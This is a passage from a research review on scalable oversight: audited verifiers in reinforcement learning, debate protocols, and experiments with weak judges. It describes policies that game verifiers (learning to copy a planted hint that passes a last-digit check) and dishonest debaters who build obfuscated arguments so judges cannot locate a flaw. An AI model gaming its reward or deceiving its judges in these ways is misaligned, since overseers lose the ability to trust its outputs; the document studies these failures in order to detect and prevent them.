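In *Audit-First VAPO*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) describe a system that limits both the number of calls to the stronger judge and the share of updates that push the policy the wrong way. A threshold on uncertainty limits neither. They tested the system mainly with Qwen3.5-0.8B on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems.

A first verifier proposes a direction for each update, which means making an output more likely or less likely. The system computes a trust score from the signals it can observe, then chooses one of three actions:

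- If the score is above an upper threshold, it accepts the proposed update.
- If the score is between the upper and lower thresholds and some of the budget remains, it appeals to a second verifier. The update goes ahead only if the second verifier agrees with the first and is confident enough.
- Otherwise it abstains, and the output causes no update.

The system abstains when the verifiers disagree or the second verifier does not respond, so an appeal can block an update but cannot reverse it. All outputs share one budget, so early appeals can use up calls that later outputs would have needed.

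After accepting an update, the system may shrink it. Many training methods limit the size of updates, and Hu and colleagues show why this cannot replace selecting which updates to accept. Each update is a direction multiplied by a size that is never negative, so changing the size cannot reverse the direction. If a wrong answer has an advantage of +1, shrinking the advantage to +0.2 still makes the answer more likely, only more slowly. Shrinking it to 0 is the same as abstaining. To make the answer less likely, the system needs information that the answer is wrong.

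In a simulation with 1,280 fixed updates, shrinking reduced the average size of an update from 0.142 to 0.107, but 13.9% of updates still went in the wrong direction. Average progress in the right direction, after subtracting the harm, fell from 0.103 to 0.089.

### A certificate for the updates

The system chooses its thresholds with a procedure similar to the one described earlier for calibrating the thresholds of judges outside training. Here, selective risk is the share of applied updates that go in the wrong direction. The researchers list the candidate settings in advance, run each one on calibration data and save its decisions before looking at the correct labels.

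For a target risk ρ, they calculate the average excess harm:

excess harm = (wrong updates − ρ × applied updates) / all outputs

If its true value is zero or less, the selective risk meets the target. Suppose the target is 8% and a setting applies 400 updates out of 1,000, of which 20 are wrong. The excess harm is (20 − 32)/1,000, or −0.012. To allow for chance, the procedure adds a safety margin:

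margin = √(ln(3k/δ) / 2n)

Here k is the number of candidate settings, n is the number of calibration outputs, and δ is the accepted chance that the certificate is wrong, which is 5% in the experiments. With 1,000 outputs and a single candidate setting, the margin is 0.045. The total is then +0.033, so the setting fails even though only 5% of its updates were wrong.

A setting must also pass similar tests for minimum coverage and for the maximum share of appeals. The system uses the passing setting with the highest guaranteed coverage. If none passes, the system abstains on every output, and the policy learns nothing until a new calibration succeeds.

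With a target of 8%, the researchers reported these results on GSM8K:

| Method | Selective risk | Coverage | Relative cost | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apply every update | 0.0914 | 1.0000 | 1.00 | 70.5% |
| Apply a random subset | 0.0956 | 0.4138 | 1.01 | 69.8% |
| Threshold without a certificate | 0.1241 | 0.3752 | 1.03 | 72.7% |
| Certified threshold, no appeals | 0.0748 | 0.3186 | 1.04 | 73.2% |
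| Full system | 0.0697 | 0.4125 | 1.16 | 74.1% |
| Second verifier on every output | 0.0671 | 0.7368 | 1.38 | 73.5% |

The full system cut selective risk from 9.1% to 7.0% while applying 41% of the updates. The paper reports a "relative verifier cost" of 1.16, though this figure matches the increase in total computing time rather than the 18% rise in verifier calls.

A random subset of about the same size had a risk of 9.6%, so applying fewer updates does not by itself reduce the risk. The uncertified threshold did even worse. It discarded 62% of the updates, and a higher share of the remaining ones were wrong than before. Using the second verifier on every output gave a slightly lower risk than the full system and much higher coverage. A developer with enough compute may prefer this option, though its test accuracy was 0.6 points lower.

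The system met the limits of its certificate in 57 of 60 runs with several types of verifier error. The three failures are exactly the 5% that δ allows. With a stricter risk target of 6%, it met the limits in 54 of 60 runs. Six failures are more than expected but could still be due to chance.

These counts support the certificate less than they appear to. The paper lists 512 calibration examples for GSM8K, which gives a safety margin of 0.063 with a single candidate setting. Even if every applied update were right, the excess harm at the reported coverage would be −0.033, which is not low enough to offset that margin, so no setting with that coverage could pass. By the same formula, passing at the reported risk would take about 113,000 examples. Either the certificate used far more data than the paper lists, or the system should have abstained on everything. The paper also gives identical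 results for the new system and an older version in two comparisons. The 57 successes suggest that the selected settings usually met the target, but not that the formula guaranteed it.

Hu and colleagues require a new certificate whenever the policy's outputs or the verifier changes. When they reused the GSM8K certificate on SVAMP, another set of math problems, the selective risk was 10.7%, slightly higher than the 10.4% from applying every update. Recalibrating on SVAMP lowered it to 7.4%. The allowed 5% chance of failure has to cover all the certificates together.

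The main experiment used outputs saved in advance, so the policy could not learn to cause abstentions. With new outputs and a renewed certificate at every update, coverage was 42.4%, compared with 41.3% for the saved outputs. This gives no sign that the policy learned to avoid judgment, but training lasted only 64 updates.

### When accepted errors grow

Both systems let a wrong output through if the first evaluator seems reliable on it. Moya and colleagues worked out when training makes such accepted errors more common. They divide a policy's outputs into correct ones (G), accepted errors (H) and rejected ones (N), and assume that the verifier accepts every correct output. For each group, s is the direction of change in the policy's parameters that raises the logarithm of the group's probability fastest. If q is the share of accepted outputs that are errors, then q grows when:

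(s_H − s_G) · (s_G − s_N) + q × |s_H − s_G|² > 0

The first term measures whether changes that favor correct outputs over rejected ones also favor accepted errors over correct outputs. For example, correct answers might be more neatly formatted than rejected ones, and accepted errors neater still. A policy that learns to write neatly would then shift toward the accepted errors. The term can also be negative, in which case it limits these errors.

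The second term is never negative. It arises because the policy learns from its own outputs, so errors that are already common have more influence on the next update. The term grows with q if nothing else changes, so accepted errors can reinforce themselves.

Suppose, for example, that a policy has three possible answers to a prompt and a separate adjustable score for each. It gives the correct answer 20% of the time, an accepted error 30% and a rejected answer 50%. The average update raises the score of each accepted answer in proportion to its probability times the probability of a rejection. That is 0.2 × 0.5, or 0.10, for the correct answer and 0.3 × 0.5, or 0.15, for the error. Both earn the same reward, but the error's score rises more because the error was more common at the start.

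A growing share of errors among accepted outputs does not always mean fewer correct answers, because the verifier also accepts more outputs overall. In simulations where the verifier initially accepted two thirds of outputs, correctness kept improving when 10% of those accepted were errors, improved and then fell at 30%, and fell from the start at 50%. The characteristics of the rejected outputs also mattered. When Moya and colleagues changed only these and kept the initial error share at 30%, correctness fell early in one version and rose throughout in another.

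These results describe idealized training with exact gradients and very small steps. The condition also applies only to the current policy, so errors that are growing now may stop growing later.

### Two answers whose labels could be swapped

Moya and colleagues proved that no method can guarantee fewer accepted errors from the training record alone without risking the loss of correct answers. This goes further than the earlier result that training logs cannot reveal those errors.

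Suppose a prompt asks when a little-known bridge opened, and the verifier accepts both 1931 and 1934. The policy answers 1931 in 40% of its outputs, 1934 in 30%, and something the verifier rejects in the rest. There are two possibilities:

| | If the bridge opened in 1931 | If the bridge opened in 1934 |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for "1931" | 1 | 1 |
| Reward for "1934" | 1 | 1 |
| Correct outputs | 40% | 30% |
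| Accepted errors | 30% | 40% |
| Effect of making "1934" less common | Removes errors | Removes correct answers |

The rewards are the same in both cases, so any method that uses only the training record must treat them the same way. If it makes 1934 less common, it helps in one case and hurts in the other. If it makes both answers less common, it removes correct answers whichever date is right.

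One of the two answers must be wrong, but the record does not show which one. For any accepted answer, a method that predicts whether it is correct will therefore be wrong at least half the time under one of the two labelings. Collecting more verdicts from the same verifier does not change this.

The proof also covers common safeguards. Many developers add a penalty that keeps the policy close to its starting point. This limits how much accepted errors can increase, but it limits improvement equally and cannot remove errors the starting policy already makes. Moya and colleagues simulated a different penalty, which discourages policies whose reward is very sensitive to small changes, and evaluated the same training run under both labelings. No update reduced errors while preserving correct answers under both labelings.

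A judge's confidence score is also the same whichever date is right, because it depends only on the prompt, the answer and the judge. The score may still be a useful guide if low confidence usually accompanies errors, but to check this, a developer needs examples with known labels, which come from outside the training record.

The proof shows that success can't be guaranteed, but it is still possible in particular cases. Someone who knows the bridge's history could resolve the example immediately, and knowledge of a task can rule out many possible labelings.

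### Using audits to correct the updates

Moya and colleagues use audits, which provide the missing labels, to change the training updates directly. They estimate which change in the policy's parameters would make accepted errors more likely, then subtract some of that change from the normal update.

Simply subtracting it can also suppress correct answers, because the same parameters affect both. The method therefore removes the part of the correction that would change total acceptance. Every accepted output is either correct or an error, so when the remaining correction reduces accepted errors, it increases accepted correct answers by the same amount.

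For example, suppose a normal update would raise acceptance by 2 percentage points, with correct answers rising by 0.5 and errors by 1.5. If the correction lowers the change in errors by 2 points, errors fall by 0.5 and correct answers rise by 2.5, so total acceptance still rises by 2. With a correction smaller than 1.5 points, errors would still grow, but more slowly.

Auditing every accepted output would be expensive, so the method can audit a random sample. It then weights each error it finds by the inverse of the audit probability, as described earlier for a judge's verdicts. If the probability is 25%, each error counts four times. This gives the right correction on average, as long as every accepted output has some chance of being audited.

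The researchers tested the method on a small language model, Qwen2-0.5B. The task was to replace each of six digits with a pair of digits according to given rules. The verifier checked only the last pair of the 12-digit answer. Each prompt also contained a hint with a wrong beginning and a correct last pair, so copying the hint earned a full reward. Before reinforcement learning, the model learned from examples of correct answers, copied hints and rejected answers. These are the results on test prompts after 20 rounds of training, averaged over five runs:

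| Training | Accepted | Correct | Accepted errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 69.5% | 30.5% | 39.1% |
| GRPO without audits | 99.4% | 2.2% | 97.2% |
| All accepted outputs audited | 98.9% | 97.2% | 1.7% |
| Half audited | 99.1% | 93.9% | 5.2% |
| A quarter audited | 99.5% | 95.2% | 4.4% |

Without audits, the policy learned to copy the hint almost every time. Auditing a quarter of accepted outputs prevented this with an average of 72 audits per run, compared with 293 for full auditing. The acceptance rates are almost the same in the last four rows, so someone who saw only those rates would not notice that one policy was almost always wrong.

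The labels mattered more than the refinement that preserves acceptance. With the simpler correction, which omits that refinement, 98.4% of test prompts were answered correctly under full auditing and 96.1% with a quarter audited. The refinement sped up early learning, though. After five rounds with full auditing, correctness on a separate set of prompts was 85.0% with the refinement and 65.6% without it.

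This task favored audits. More than a third of the initial outputs were accepted errors, mostly of one obvious type, so even a few audits would find many of them. The audits were also always right. The researchers did not compare their method with the simpler option of changing an audited error's reward from 1 to 0.

### Why confident verdicts need audits too

Escalation triggered by uncertainty does not meet the condition that every accepted output has some chance of an audit. It sends outputs below the confidence threshold to a stronger evaluator but never rechecks those above it. If the first evaluator makes confident errors, the policy can exploit them indefinitely, as some policies have done with confident judges. Hu and colleagues' calibration data includes confident verdicts, but its labels describe outputs at the time of calibration, and the policy may develop new errors afterwards.

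Suppose an evaluator is unsure about 100 of 1,000 outputs and confidently accepts the other 900. Thirty of the uncertain outputs are wrong, as are 27 (3%) of the accepted ones. Escalating all 100 uncertain outputs to a reliable evaluator finds the 30 errors among them but none of the 27 among the accepted outputs.

A random audit of 5% of the confident acceptances adds 45 checks and has about a 75% chance of finding at least one of the 27 errors. If training then raises the number of confident errors to 270, an audit of the same size finds about 13 or 14. A small audit can therefore reveal a blind spot as the policy begins to exploit it, even if the audit is too small to correct every update. It cannot prove that there is no blind spot, because even if all 45 audited outputs are correct, the error rate among confident acceptances could still be as high as about 6% (95% upper bound).

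A developer can audit some outputs at a higher rate than others. The weighting still works as long as the developer knows each output's chance of selection and none of the chances is zero. For example, the developer could audit more outputs of a type that is quickly becoming common. The developer can identify such types from the training record, but cannot tell from it whether the outputs are wrong.

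Some audits should also cover confident rejections. Moya and colleagues audit only acceptances because they assume that the verifier never rejects a correct output. Yue and Vance's strict judges often rejected correct answers, and the policies trained with those judges stopped naming capitals they could have named correctly. An audit of rejected answers about former states could have revealed the problem during training.

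All of this depends on an auditor that does not share the evaluator's blind spots. A stronger AI judge may still share them, since Liu and colleagues' policies also misled the larger model that served as a reference. Better candidates are a more complete test suite, a reference answer or a human expert with enough time. If none of these can establish whether an output is correct, auditing more outputs does not solve the problem.

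## Arguments a debate judge cannot settle, in theory

Escalation and audits need someone who can check the output. When nobody can check it directly, a limited judge may still be able to decide between two AI models that argue about it. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed this as a training method in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Two models answer a question and take turns making short statements, then a judge picks the winner. One model's gain is the other's loss. The method assumes that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. Later experiments have begun to test whether this holds for real judges.

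### How a dispute narrows to one claim

Suppose a proposer claims that there are seven prime numbers below 16, when there are six. The judge can add and can test one number, but has no time to test them all. The proposer has to say how many primes are in each half of the range, and a critic picks a half where the count is wrong. They repeat this until one number is left:

| Range in dispute | Proposer's count | Proposer's split | Critic picks |
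|---|---|---|---|
| 0–15 | 7 | 4 in 0–7, 3 in 8–15 | 8–15 |
| 8–15 | 3 | 1 in 8–11, 2 in 12–15 | 12–15 |
| 12–15 | 2 | 1 in 12–13, 1 in 14–15 | 14–15 |
| 14–15 | 1 | 14 is not prime, 15 is | 15 |

The judge sees that 15 is 3 × 5, so the critic wins. If the total is wrong, the count for at least one half is also wrong, so the critic can always narrow the error down to a single number. For a million numbers, this takes at most 20 splits.

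Irving and colleagues proved that debate can settle any problem in PSPACE, the problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, even if this takes exponential time. A judge who sees only an answer and one supporting argument can settle only problems in NP, where a correct answer comes with a proof that is quick to check. The debate result assumes that both debaters play perfectly and have unlimited computing power.

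Irving and colleagues also suggest that, when a question is too hard to settle, the judge should reward a debater who admits ignorance and successfully argues that it is justified. For example, a debater might claim that nobody can decide a board game position within 100 moves, and the opponent can refute this by winning within 100 moves. The developer would notice if debaters pleaded ignorance too often. But a debater who should admit ignorance and doesn't may go undetected if the opponent cannot prove that ignorance is justified.

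### Flaws that nobody can find

Real debaters have limited computing power. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported on debates between people about physics problems. A dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal flaw that neither side could locate. Barnes and Christiano call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

In one of their recipes, a debater defends a false claim F by picking another claim A that is as likely to be true as false, then arguing that A is true and that A implies F. Exactly one of these two statements is false, but someone who doesn't know whether A is true cannot tell which. Splitting both statements in the same way gives four statements, one of them false. After ten rounds there are 1,024, and someone who checks 50 at random has about a 5% chance of finding the false one.

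The honest debater may still know that the conclusion is false. A quick test can show that a large number is not prime without revealing its factors. If a dishonest debater claims that the number has no prime factor below X and none above X, the honest debater knows that one of these claims is wrong. To reliably say which one, the honest debater would have to factor the number, which may be practically impossible. Barnes and Christiano think a judge could learn to recognize this trick, but they found no similar sign in the physics arguments.

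If a dishonest critic insists that a long, correct argument contains a flaw somewhere, the argument can look the same to the judge as an obfuscated one. Every step the judge checks in the correct argument is right, but so is almost every step in the obfuscated one. Barnes and Christiano conclude that a judge can trust an argument only if it is small enough for the judge to search for a single flaw, or robust enough that it fails only when many steps are wrong.

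### Who gains from each default

Suppose a debate ends with the critic insisting on a flaw that nobody has located. The judge could rule for the proposer, rule for the critic or declare no result:

| Default | False answer, obfuscated argument | True answer, long argument |
|---|---|---|
| Rule for the proposer | Proposer wins wrongly | Proposer wins rightly |
| Rule for the critic | Critic wins rightly | Critic wins wrongly |
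| No result | Proposer escapes a loss | Critic escapes a loss |

Ruling for the proposer in undecided debates teaches it that a false answer can win if the argument is tangled enough. If 90% of these debates concern true answers at first, this default is right 90% of the time, but its accuracy is likely to fall during training.

Ruling for the critic removes that reward, but a critic can then defeat a true answer by alleging a flaw it hasn't found. The proposer may stop giving true answers that need a long argument, much as Yue and Vance's policies stopped naming capitals that a strict judge doubted. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) uses a limited version of this default, in which the judge is instructed to mark a math solution incorrect if it cites an advanced result without proving it.

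Declaring no result helps whichever side would have lost. If a win is worth +1, a loss −1 and no result 0, a proposer with a false answer gains a point by making the debate impossible to settle, and so does a critic facing a true answer. Under Irving and colleagues' rule about ignorance, a debater doesn't get this benefit automatically, but has to argue that the question cannot be settled. In an obfuscated debate, however, the critic could make that argument against true and false answers alike. The proposer could refute it only by showing that the judge can check the original argument, so the outcome would often be the same as ruling for the critic.

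### Replacing the verdict with probabilities

In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) designed debates that an honest side can win with a manageable amount of computation. But the debaters have to write out the whole argument in steps a person could judge, which gives up much of the benefit of narrowing the dispute.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, kept the narrowing but no longer require the critic to find the flaw. (The protocol dates from 2025, and the 2026 version corrects an error in the main theorem.) The critic becomes an estimator, and the debate works like this:

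1. The prover says whether a claim is true. The estimator gives the probability that it is true, and the prover says whether that probability is too low, too high or about right.
2. The prover breaks the claim into parts. Both sides have agreed on a rule for how the parts determine the claim.
3. The estimator gives a probability for every combination of true and false parts.
4. The prover picks one part and says whether the estimator's probability for it is too low, too high or about right.
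5. They repeat steps 2 to 4 on that part until a human can judge the remaining claim directly.

After each split, the payoff depends on whether the estimator's probabilities for the parts fit its earlier probability for the claim. On average, the prover receives:

weight × direction × (probability implied by the parts − earlier probability)

The direction is +1 if the prover said "too low", −1 for "too high" and 0 for "about right". In the last round, the human's verdict, 1 or 0, replaces the implied probability. The prover also gets a small initial reward, which is larger if the estimator gives the prover's answer a high probability. The estimator loses whatever the prover gains.

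Suppose the claim is true but the estimator gives it 30%, and the prover says "too low". If the estimator's probabilities for the parts imply 80%, the prover earns 0.5 times that round's weight. The estimator can avoid this by underrating the parts too. The prover then picks the most underrated part, and the error carries down to the claim that the human checks. If the human confirms a claim that the estimator rated at 40%, the prover earns 0.6 times the final weight. The weights grow each round so that this gain exceeds the prover's earlier losses.

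Now suppose the prover defends a false claim with the four statements described above, exactly one of which is false. The estimator doesn't know which, so it gives each one a 75% chance of being true. It also reports that exactly one is false, which gives the main claim a probability of 0. If the prover picks a statement for the human to check and says that 75% is too low, its average gain is:

0.75 × 0.25 − 0.25 × 0.75 = 0

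Saying "too high" also gains nothing on average, and the initial reward is zero because the estimator gave the prover's answer no chance of being right. The estimator has therefore defeated the argument without finding its flaw, whereas a critic who had to name the false statement would have failed three times out of four.

The estimator expresses the uncertainty here, while the human still gives a yes-or-no verdict on the final claim. Barnes and Christiano had already found that picking a winner works badly when debaters state probabilities. If a claim has a 98% chance of being true, a dishonest debater who says 99.99% will look more accurate than an honest one who says 98%, 98% of the time. Barnes and Christiano therefore switched to a scoring rule that heavily penalizes confident mistakes.

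### What the theorem guarantees

The main theorem has one part for honest provers and one for dishonest ones. Let d be the number of times the debaters split a claim, and let ρ measure how fragile the argument is. An honest prover can earn an average of at least 1/ρ^(d+1) against any estimator, provided that it can answer every part correctly and that its argument is stable enough. Against any given prover, some estimator can limit the average reward across questions to:

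(share of answers that are correct) / ρ^(d+1) + η

The term η is an allowance for error that the estimator can reduce by using more computation. With ρ at 4 and two splits, an honest prover earns at least 1/64, or about 0.016. A prover that is right 60% of the time earns at most 0.009 plus η, so it has a reason to become more accurate. Going from three parts to six in each split raises the bound on the estimator's computation about a thousandfold, so each split must have few parts.

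The stability condition limits how much small errors can matter. If each part has at most an ε chance of being wrong, the conclusion may have at most a ρ × ε chance of changing. Suppose the claim is that most of 99 studies support a drug. If 66 support it, 17 of them would have to be wrong to change the majority, so ρ is 66/17, or about 4. If only 50 support it, one error is enough, so ρ is 50. In a proof where every step is necessary, ρ equals the number of steps.

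When an argument is too fragile, the estimator can be badly wrong about the claim while being only slightly wrong about each part. The prover cannot earn enough reward from these small errors, so a true answer may lose. The limit on dishonest provers still holds. In effect, the protocol rules against the prover on fragile arguments, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues argue that it must, because it cannot tell which of them are true. But a true answer needs only one stable argument, and training rewards the prover for finding it. For mathematical claims, they suggest requiring proofs that Lean can check.

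The condition also has to hold on nearly every question. With ρ at 4 and two splits, the theorem guarantees 95% accuracy only if stability fails on no more than about one question in 6,400. It also assumes that the prover commits to a strategy and the estimator responds almost as well as it can. If stable arguments are unavailable too often, the prover's average payoff falls below a known threshold. The developer can then tell from the average that the guarantee does not apply, but not which answers are unreliable.

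### Making fragility an objection

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) describes a debate in which the critic can object that an argument is fragile. The proposer breaks a claim into parts and states which ones are true. The critic then either wins the debate by showing that the conclusion is too sensitive to errors in the parts, or picks a part to examine.

In the example with 66 supporting studies, if the conclusion is false, at least 17 of the 66 are wrong, so a critic who picks one at random has at least a 26% chance of finding an error. If only 50 of 99 studies support the claim, the chance could be as low as 2%, but the critic can win by pointing out that one error would change the result. This is fairer than letting the critic win by alleging a hidden flaw, because the critic has to show that the argument is fragile, although true but fragile arguments still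 lose.

The guarantee holds for each question, not just on average, and honesty is the best strategy for both sides whatever the opponent does. The chance of catching a lie in one debate can still be low, at 1/ρ^d. With three splits (d = 3), that is 1 in 64 if ρ is 4 and 1 in 125,000 if ρ is 50. Li and colleagues proved that no protocol can do fundamentally better if it only asks the human for verdicts and uses no other knowledge of how the human judges.

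### How a few wrong verdicts spread

These guarantees assume that the human's verdicts on the final claims are correct. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when some verdicts are wrong. In the paper, debaters have to learn which arguments convince the judge, and they see only the verdicts, not the correct answers.

One proof uses a yes-or-no question that comes up repeatedly. If the answer is "no", the judge always says "no". If it is "yes", exactly one of, say, 40 possible arguments convinces the judge. Each debate can test two arguments, so 20 debates are enough to settle the question. If the debaters alternate between the two answers during those debates, they make at most 10 mistakes.

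If the judge may wrongly say "no" up to five times, a single "no" no longer rules out an argument, because it might be the right one. The proof shows that any learning method can then make about 50 mistakes on average in 200 debates, although at most 2.5% of the verdicts are wrong. In general, if a problem allows d mistakes with a perfect judge, k wrong verdicts can raise that to the order of k × d. In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees a label after every prediction, k wrong labels lead to about k mistakes plus smaller terms.

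This is a worst case, where the errors fall exactly on the verdicts that would have revealed the answer. Lechner and colleagues also found a method for cooperating debaters that makes at most 16 × k × d mistakes on average. Cooperation can help even with a perfect judge. In another of their examples, cooperating debaters make at most one mistake, while opposing debaters can be wrong half the time.

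Their judge always says yes or no, but the example with 40 arguments suggests how abstaining could help. If the judge abstained those five times instead of wrongly saying "no", the debaters would know to repeat the affected debates. They would need at most 25 debates and make at most 13 mistakes. This works only if the judge recognizes the cases it would get wrong and the same question comes up again.

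### Theory with a "don't know" verdict

No published debate theorem appears to give the judge an explicit option to abstain, with its own payoff for the debaters. Li and colleagues use ⊥ when the agreed rule rejects how a proposer has broken up a claim, but they assume this never happens in a debate. *Multi-Agent Debate for Belief Optimization in Defeasible Domains* (2026) describes a working system in which an AI adjudicator can call an exchange "unresolved" instead of siding with the critique or the rebuttal, but this is not a result about what debaters learn from that option.

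The closest theory concerns classification. In *Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers* (2022), a verifier called Arthur sees selected evidence about an item and either names its class or answers "Don't know!" Merlin selects evidence to help Arthur, and Morgana selects evidence to mislead him. *Neural Concept Verifier* (2025) explains that Morgana succeeds only if Arthur names a wrong class, so abstaining is a good response to her. But abstaining counts as a failure when Merlin selects the evidence. The guarantee requires Arthur to do well with both Merlin and Morgana, so it excludes a verifier that always abstains.

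Debate lacks these fixed roles. Either side may be the honest one, so no one can apply a rule that treats abstention as a success against a misleading debater without knowing which debater is misleading.

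## Experiments with debate and weak judges

The theorems in the last section mostly assume that a person judges the final claim correctly. Experiments test whether debate helps judges who often make mistakes. Most compare debate with consultancy, in which one model argues for an answer unopposed.

### People who could decline to judge

In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues hired 16 people to judge questions about long texts. Each question had one right and one wrong answer. Human writers had argued for each answer, with quotations from the text, and other writers had replied to those arguments. The judges could consult the text but had only five minutes per verdict. They gave one verdict after reading the arguments and another after reading the replies. For comparison, they also judged questions with the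 quotations but no arguments.

The judges answered on a slider with seven positions. The middle position meant abstaining, and positions further from it expressed more confidence in one of the answers. At first, the payments applied Chow's rule by making abstaining the best choice for anyone less than 60% sure. If abstaining pays nothing, a 60% threshold means that a wrong answer costs 1.5 times what a right one earns, since 0.6 × 1 = 0.4 × 1.5.

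The judges were more confident than the researchers had expected, so the researchers raised the threshold to 75%. At that level, a wrong answer costs three times what a right one earns. These are the verdicts after the second round:

| | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Errors among verdicts given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% threshold, no arguments | 74.8% | 17.5% | 7.7% | 19.0% |
| 60% threshold, with arguments | 72.2% | 20.7% | 7.1% | 22.3% |
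| 75% threshold, no arguments | 66.7% | 13.7% | 19.6% | 17.0% |
| 75% threshold, with arguments | 64.7% | 13.3% | 22.0% | 17.1% |

The arguments did not help judges. At the lower threshold, judges who read them were wrong slightly more often, and at the higher threshold there was no difference. Neither the arguments nor the payments had a statistically significant effect on the accuracy of the answers judges gave.

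The payments changed how often judges abstained. When judges had arguments to consider, the higher threshold increased abstentions by 14.9 percentage points, while the share of right answers fell by 7.5 points and the share of wrong answers by 7.4. If the questions were equally hard in both rounds, the judges would have been right on only about half of the additional cases where they abstained, so abstaining was sensible.

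More recent evidence on human judges is more favorable to debate. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) recruited 507 people to judge claims about ten little-known scientific and technological developments. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended opposing statements in the debates. Judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it, but was almost unchanged by consultancy (51.3% before and 48.8% after).

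Accuracy was low at the start partly because about half the participants held a false belief about the topic. The final accuracy is also uncertain. The percentages imply that 92 people judged these debates, which gives a 95% interval from about 47% to 68%. The debates improved people's verdicts, but their final accuracy may have been no better than chance.

These judges had to choose a side, but they also rated their confidence from 0 to 100. In a larger group that included people who later discussed the debate with others, 61.3% of verdicts were right. Of the 27.6% of verdicts with a confidence of at least 85, 75.0% were right. By subtraction, about 56% of the other verdicts were right. The ratings were therefore informative, but a system that abstained whenever confidence was below 85 would abstain on almost three quarters of cases and still be wrong on a quarter of those it judged.

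### When a critic helps an AI judge

Many early experiments let AI debaters read a text that the judge could not see. Debate often helped, but perhaps only because the debaters quoted evidence that the judge lacked. A broader test in 2024 covered math, coding, logic and questions about images, and found smaller gains over consultancy. On tasks without hidden information, judges who read a debate did not consistently do better than judges who answered alone.

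*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) studied judges that could see the whole task. A strong model proposed a solution to a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle. A critic, another copy of the same model, could agree or disagree with the solution. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. In the consultancy version, the proposer argued for its solution without a critic.

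The researchers scored the judges with macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognizing right and wrong solutions, so a judge cannot score well by accepting everything. They also examined samples of the judges' correct verdicts to see how often the judge had checked the solution itself:

| Debater and judge | Task | Problems the judge could solve | Gain over consultancy | Judge checked: consultancy | Judge checked: debate |
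|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 65% | +14.0 points | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 13% | +14.0 points | 88% | 91% |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Logic | 29% | +15.7 points | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 59% | +1.4 points | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | 52% | −0.2 points | 67% | 53% |

A simpler prompt improved the judge's performance without a critic, which reduced the gain for the first pair to 7.3 points. The small differences for the last two pairs could be due to chance.

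Elasky and colleagues suggest that debate helps only when the critic is better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checks the critic's objections instead of just summarizing them. Both conditions held for the first three pairs and failed for the other two, so the experiment cannot show whether one matters more. The researchers treat this explanation as a hypothesis because they tested only five pairs.

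Their later update, *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026), adds a math task and instead describes the pattern as a minimum level of capability that the judge needs. That level cannot simply be a success rate on the task, because Gemini 3 Flash solved only 13% of its puzzles and benefited from debate, while gpt-oss-20B solved 59% of its programming problems and did not benefit.

Results with AI judges in Carro and colleagues' study were also mixed. After a debate, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, though that drop could be due to chance. The accuracy of the much smaller Gemma-3-4B fell from 72% to 48%. When accuracy fell, the critic may still have found a real flaw, but as *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) points out, exposing a flaw helps only if the judge recognizes it.

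In Elasky and colleagues' experiments, the critic's first message produced nearly all of the benefit. In 94% to 99% of cases, judges who saw only the opening statements gave the same verdict as judges who saw the full debate. A developer who only needs labels could skip the later rounds, although they might still be useful in training.

### Why fewer false acceptances matter for training

For the three pairs that benefited, debate reduced the judge's rate of accepting wrong solutions by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points and left its rate of rejecting right ones about the same.

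In an invented example, a judge accepts 90% of right solutions and 30% of wrong ones, so a policy earns 0.60 more reward on average from a right solution than from a wrong one. If a critic helps the judge reduce false acceptances to 21%, the difference grows to 0.69. Given 60 right and 40 wrong solutions, the judge would accept about 8 wrong ones instead of 12, and the share of rewarded solutions that are wrong would fall from 18% to 13%.

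False rejections can push a policy away from right answers, as when Yue and Vance's policies stopped naming capitals they could have named correctly. Elasky and colleagues understate this harm when they argue that false acceptances are the more harmful mistake because they reinforce flawed reasoning, while false rejections only withhold a reward. A critic is clearly useful if it lowers both kinds of error, but it may not be if it makes the judge reject more right and wrong answers alike.

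These figures also come from models that had not trained against the judge, so they may not hold for a policy that has.

### Letting the models settle their disagreement

In most debates, neither side can concede, so the judge always has to decide between them. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested a format in which two models start with different answers and look for the point their disagreement depends on. In each round, either model can keep its answer or adopt the other's. They stop when they agree or after five rounds, and then a weaker judge chooses an answer.

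The researchers used graduate-level and other expert-level multiple-choice questions on which exactly one of the two models was initially right. The table shows average accuracy over three sets of questions and two judges, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B:

| Method | GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 | GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.2% | 19.9% | 19.6% |
| Debate | 52.2% | 46.3% | 49.2% |
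| Two models argue separately | 59.3% | 54.6% | 57.0% |
| Disagreement resolution | 56.5% | 67.6% | 62.1% |
| *For comparison:* the more accurate model's first answer | 64.4% | 64.9% | 64.6% |

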